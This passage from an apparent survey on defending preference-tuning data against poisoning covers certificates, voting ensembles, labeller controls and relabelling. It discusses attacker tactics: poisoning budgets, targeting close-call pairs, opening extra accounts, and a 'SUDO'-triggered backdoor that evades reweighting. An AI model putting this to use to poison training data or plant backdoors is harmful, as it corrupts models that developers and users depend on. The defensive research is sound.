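A certificate is a proven upper limit on the harm that any attack of a given kind can do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates certificates against an attacker who watches the model learn and adjusts the attack in response. At each step, the model receives a poisoned example with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker sees the current weights $\theta$ and can choose any poisoned example $z$ within a permitted range.

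Let $L(\theta)$ be the harm that the attacker wants to maximise. For any suitable function $\lambda$ of the weights, the long-run average harm is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Bigl(L(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda(\theta')\bigr]-\lambda(\theta)\Bigr),$$

where $\theta'$ is the next set of weights. Over a long run, the changes in $\lambda$ cancel out on average, so the average harm can't exceed the largest possible value of the expression in brackets. Bose and colleagues look for a quadratic $\lambda$ that makes this limit as small as possible, then use the limit to choose a learning rate and a strength of regularisation.

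The calculation already assumes an attacker who sees everything, so the attacker's knowledge doesn't weaken the certificate. In image-classification tests with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, all the attacks tried did less harm than the certificates allowed. Certificates were also calculated for a reward model trained on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score single answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

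This is still far from real preference tuning. The reward model was linear, with 30 features taken from BERT, and it learned from scores instead of preference pairs. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The certificate also describes the long-run average of continuous training, which a single-epoch run may never reach. To rule out a backdoor, the developer would need to define the harm on prompts that contain the trigger, so they would have to know or guess it. Strong regularisation makes it harder for the model to learn from a few unusual examples, including honest ones.

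An older method gives a guarantee for any kind of model. The developer splits the pairs into separate shares, using a fixed rule that depends only on each pair's text, and trains one reward model on each share. The models then vote on which of two answers is better. A poisoned pair can affect only one model. If 101 models vote 90 to 11, changing 39 votes still leaves a majority of 51 to 50, so 39 poisoned pairs cannot change the result, even if the attacker knows how the developer split the data.

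This number is small compared with the attacks described earlier. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with 212 of about 42,500 pairs. To withstand 212 poisoned pairs, the defence would need at least 425 models, even if they all agreed, and each would train on only about 100 pairs. The developer would also have to run all 425 models to compare two answers.

The vote can override rare honest pairs just as it can override poisoned ones. If a dataset has three pairs about a rare metabolic disease, at most three of the 425 models will learn from them, and the other 422 can outvote those three. Any guarantee that no three pairs can change a result also prevents three honest pairs from changing it.

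### Controlling who supplies the labels

Collecting more labels can provide information that a training run can't. Luo and colleagues prove that one label is often too little to reveal a flip, even for a developer who knows exactly how opinion on the pair is divided. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped has an error rate equal to the share of people who hold the minority view, which is 40% for a pair that splits people 60 to 40 and 10% for one that splits them 90 to 10. By their theorem, a developer can reliably identify every flip among 100,000 pairs if all the true margins are somewhat above 11.5. At a margin of 11.5, only about one person in 100,000 disagrees with the majority.

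With several labels per pair, an attacker has to outvote honest labellers. Suppose 1% of labellers are malicious and the developer assigns three labellers to each pair at random. If the honest labellers all agree, the attacker needs two of the three votes, which happens for about 0.03% of pairs. With one labeller per pair, the attacker would control 1% of pairs.

Majority voting gives no such protection on disputed pairs. If honest opinion splits 60 to 40, two honest labellers disagree 48% of the time, so the third decides. An attacker who decides 1% of pairs when each has one labeller would, with three labellers, vote on about 3% and decide nearly half of those, or 1.4% of all pairs. An attacker like RankPoison's, who flips only close calls, could still succeed. A majority vote also discards the minority's honest labels. Training on all three labels would preserve the disagreement, but it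 would also keep the malicious votes.

Limiting how many pairs each person may label forces an attacker to control more accounts. If the limit is 50 of 42,500 pairs, an attacker needs five accounts to poison 212 pairs, and 42 to poison the roughly 2,100 that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt the language model. Random assignment also keeps the attacker from choosing the best targets. Five accounts would receive 250 pairs, and only about one of these would be among the 212 pairs with the widest margins, which are the ones the attacker in Pathmanathan and colleagues' work would want to flip. RankPoison is less selective. A quarter of the dataset was suitable for it, so an attacker could use about 60 of the 250 pairs.

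These figures are simple arithmetic estimates that assume accounts are hard to get. An attacker who knows the limit can open more accounts, which may cost almost nothing when the labels are votes from chatbot users. The limit can also exclude honest data, such as when one specialist wrote all the pairs about a rare disease. A developer could exempt trusted specialists. The developer could also take the reward-model and fine-tuning data from separate sources, as Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend.

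### Relabelling instead of deleting

When a detector flags a pair, the developer can correct its label instead of deleting it. Luo and colleagues automate this with RW-DPO, which gives each pair a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

Every pair starts with a weight of 1, which gives ordinary DPO, and keeps it unless the model contradicts the pair's label strongly enough. A weight of ½ makes the pair irrelevant, and 0 reverses its label. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model this way with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, and the model beat one trained by ordinary DPO on the clean labels.

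RW-DPO can do more harm than deletion if the model is wrong. Like PLC-DPO, it might push the model towards the faulty proof in the two-proofs example. In the medicines example, the model would learn the attacker's preference in the first round of DPO, so RW-DPO might reverse some of the 200 remaining honest labels. The theory for RW-DPO covers flips chosen by an attacker, but only for linear models, and it assumes that the first round points in the right direction. If the model had learned a backdoor well, the poisoned examples would keep their full weight because the model's preferences would match their labels.

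Trusted people can avoid some of these mistakes by relabelling pairs without seeing the original label. People who reviewed 100 flagged pairs for Min and colleagues found 38 correctly labelled and 47 mislabelled. Deleting all 100 would have discarded the 38 correct pairs, while relabelling would have kept them and corrected the 47.

Relabelling also makes a detector's false alarms less harmful. In the earlier example with 100,000 pairs, a detector flagged 900 poisoned pairs and 9,900 honest ones. If trusted labellers are right 95% of the time, they would correct 855 of the poisoned pairs and keep the right label on about 9,400 of the honest ones. They would also introduce about 500 new errors, probably mostly on the hardest pairs, which might therefore need a specialist or more than one opinion. Checking the 10,800 flagged pairs would take far fewer labels than the 200,000 needed for two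 more opinions on every pair.

If a backdoor was planted by swapping labels, training on the corrected pairs could even help counter it. When a harmful request ends in "SUDO" and the refusal is now marked as chosen, the model learns to refuse despite the trigger. This should weaken the effect of any poisoned pairs that the detector missed.

Relabelling can't repair a poisoned pair whose label is already defensible, such as the "Venetian Blinds" example.
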